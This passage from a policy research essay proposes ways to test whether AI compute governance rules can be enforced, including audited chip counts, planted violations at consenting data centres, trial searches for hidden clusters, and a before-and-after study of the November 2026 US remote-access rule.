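False alarms matter because violations are probably rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five of 500 sites are breaking the rule. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites would flag four or five violators and about ten innocent sites. About two out of three investigations would then disrupt lawful work, and the study should count that disruption.

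Response times have received little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the detection of a violation. Epoch AI mentions a long gap between BIS's hold on shipments from the server maker Super Micro to a suspected front company and the indictment that made the allegations public. Prosecutors often have good reasons to wait, but a study should separately record the dates of the alert, the order to stop and the actual stop.

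### An audited count of chips

A count of chips should start from chip makers' sales records, because a list drawn up by owners would leave out any chips they were hiding. Auditors would choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners could also be required to send chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, too little time to retrieve many of them from another country. This should not disrupt data centres much, since technicians at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45% of its GPUs each year.

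The number of chips auditors must sample depends on the usage rule. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations could fail if about 0.1% of the world's chips were missing and held by the same party. If auditors found all of 3,000 randomly chosen chips, they could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% were missing. A ceiling of 10²⁸ could withstand the loss of about 11% of chips, so a sample of about 25, all found, would give the same confidence that losses were below that level.

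Even a sample that found some chips missing would be much more informative than today's estimates. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about 1% to 7% of the world's stock. If the true figure were 3%, a random sample of 1,000 chips would typically narrow the range to between 2% and 4%.

Auditors would have to guard against fake servers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Auditors who checked only the labels would have recorded full compliance. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs. A stronger test would be to have each chip sign a message with its secret key.

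A missing chip isn't proof of smuggling. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, were diverted. Auditors would need time to trace chips that were in storage, in repair or with a new owner, and should report how many they could not account for.

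The sample should include older chip models, because *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that an evader could add old, unregistered chips to a hidden training run. It would still miss Huawei's chips unless China opened its manufacturers' records. No central register of chip owners exists, and BIS would struggle to build one with its present staff and technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall. They suggest accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet.

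### Planted violations at consenting data centres

The number of real violations caught is a poor measure of enforcement because nobody knows how many go undetected. Suppose there are 100 violations a year and inspectors catch 10% of them, or 10 cases. If a new rule halves the number of violations and raises the detection rate to 40%, inspectors will catch 20, and official statistics will show violations doubling.

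Researchers can avoid this problem by planting violations themselves. At data centres that had agreed to take part, a separate team would run harmless training jobs that broke a mock rule, mixed in with ordinary work. The inspectors wouldn't know when these jobs ran. Because the researchers would know how many jobs they had planted, they could calculate the detection rate directly. They would also need plenty of periods without planted jobs to measure false alarms.

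A government could afford a useful trial. Renting 1,000 H100s for a day costs about $120,000 at $5 per chip-hour, so 100 one-day tests would cost $12 million. If inspectors caught 90 of the 100, the true detection rate would probably be between 83% and 94%. Splitting the tests between ordinary and designated sites, with and without resident inspectors, would make each group's estimate less precise but would show whether the sites themselves made a difference.

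This kind of trial would probably make inspectors look better than they are. Companies with something to hide wouldn't volunteer, and operators who had agreed to a test would be less likely to tamper with meters. The team planting the jobs would also have less to gain from evading detection than a company training a valuable model. Researchers could partly correct for this by paying the team for every job the inspectors missed and letting it study their methods between rounds. Evaders who had studied a published classifier did much better against it than those who hadn't, so the study should report separate results for before and after the team studies the inspectors' methods.

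A one-day test can't show whether inspectors would notice a pattern over several weeks, or whether an employee would report it. A few longer tests would help, but they cost more and are harder to keep secret from the inspectors.

### Trial inspections outside the sites

Planting jobs at known data centres measures only how well inspectors detect rule-breaking inside them. To measure how well inspectors find chips kept elsewhere, researchers could hide small clusters on volunteers' premises and challenge inspectors to find them using sales records, electricity data and visits. For tests of electricity data alone, heaters drawing a constant 26 kilowatts could stand in for a cluster of 16 H100s and its cooling.

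The trial should record how often the data identify the right building and how often a visit there finds the cluster. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that Parshall's assumption that the search succeeds on every visit is optimistic, at least against a prepared opponent. In another case, a broker told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese company was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists the chips among those allegedly smuggled.

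Volunteers could easily hide hardware, but their clusters would not have the dozens of suppliers, technicians and employees who might talk about a real one, so the trial could underestimate detection by whistleblowers. On the other hand, the inspectors would know there was something to find, so they would be more alert than on a routine visit. The inspectors would also need permission to search other businesses in the area, and innocent owners might refuse.

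Inspectors could estimate the number of real hidden clusters by searching with two methods and counting the clusters that both find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that electricity data reveal 40 clusters and informants reveal 30, with 12 on both lists. If the methods are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 ÷ 12, or 100. The true total would probably be higher, because the best-hidden clusters are likely to escape both searches.

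### Before and after the November 2026 rule

A study could use the US rule on remote access to learn whether providers identify restricted customers and where those customers go, although the rule doesn't require chips to be in particular locations. Existing providers have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The study should treat those days as a transition and compare the months before the rule took effect with the months after February 2027.

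A study would have no good baseline for China's use of overseas data centres. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, or up to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. With a range that wide, a fall of ten percentage points would be hard to detect. BIS could collect better figures by requiring data centres to report past rentals when they apply for a licence, but this would miss data centres that never apply.

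Garcia Herrero suggests watching GPU rental prices, Malaysian server imports, licence approvals and cancelled leases. Researchers could also look for a sudden increase in customers renting just under the rule's limit of about 750 H100s. Trade records may reveal smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the gap widened after November, some customers might have switched from renting chips to smuggling them, but differences in how customs officials classify goods could also affect it.

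Too many other things changed at the same time to attribute any result to the remote-access rule alone:

- The same package introduced licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and tightened controls on chip manufacturing, as Morrison Foerster explain.
- Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Sellers may have become more careful whatever the rule said.
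- Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud providers abroad would have to use its tracking software.
- Congress was considering further export controls in the defence bill, as Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, reports.
- The trade truce between the US and China is due to end on 10 January, in the middle of the transition.

At the rate Epoch AI reports, the computing power of chips sold also rises by about 26% each quarter. If shipments to Malaysia stayed level for a quarter, they would be about a fifth lower than if they had kept up with the market.

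Researchers usually deal with such changes by comparing places that a rule affects with places it doesn't. But the remote-access controls apply to exported chips almost everywhere. The main exception is data centres in the United States, where Tan expected Chinese customers to go if they lost access abroad. Suppose, for example, that these customers rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia and 100,000 in the US before the rule, and 60,000 and 130,000 afterwards. Researchers using the standard comparison would assume that Malaysian rentals would also have grown to 130,000 without the rule, and would conclude that the rule reduced them by 70,000. Total rentals would have fallen by only 10,000.

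A study therefore has to add up rentals across countries, including chips smuggled into China. Governments and companies would have to share data they now keep secret. Better public records would help, but they tend to cover only part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, counted diverted chips using six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the total.

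### What would count for and against the requirement

Researchers should decide before the study starts how they will judge the results. Otherwise supporters could present a low number of cases as evidence of compliance and a high number as evidence of good enforcement. The table sets out some possible tests.

| Evidence | For the requirement | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Fewer chips are missing than it takes to break the ceiling | As many are missing as under a register alone |
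| Planted violations | Inspectors catch clearly more at designated sites for the same money | They do as well at existing sites |
| Trial searches | Inspectors find hidden clusters before they could finish a forbidden run | They miss most clusters, or find them too late |
| Computing by restricted users | The total falls across all countries | It moves to other countries or to smuggled chips |
| Costs | Evasion becomes much more expensive, and lawful users pay little | Small lawful users bear most of the cost |

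No single measurement would show whether the requirement makes the rules enforceable. Inspectors might catch 90% of planted violations at designated sites but only 10% of hidden clusters. That result would count against the requirement if a company knew these rates and could get chips elsewhere. It could still count in favour if a count showed that too few chips were missing for the company's planned run.

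The result would also go out of date. If the computing needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, the ceiling tested in a two-year study would have to be nine times lower by the end to give the same protection. Researchers should therefore test several ceilings at once, such as 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and repeat the count and the searches every year.
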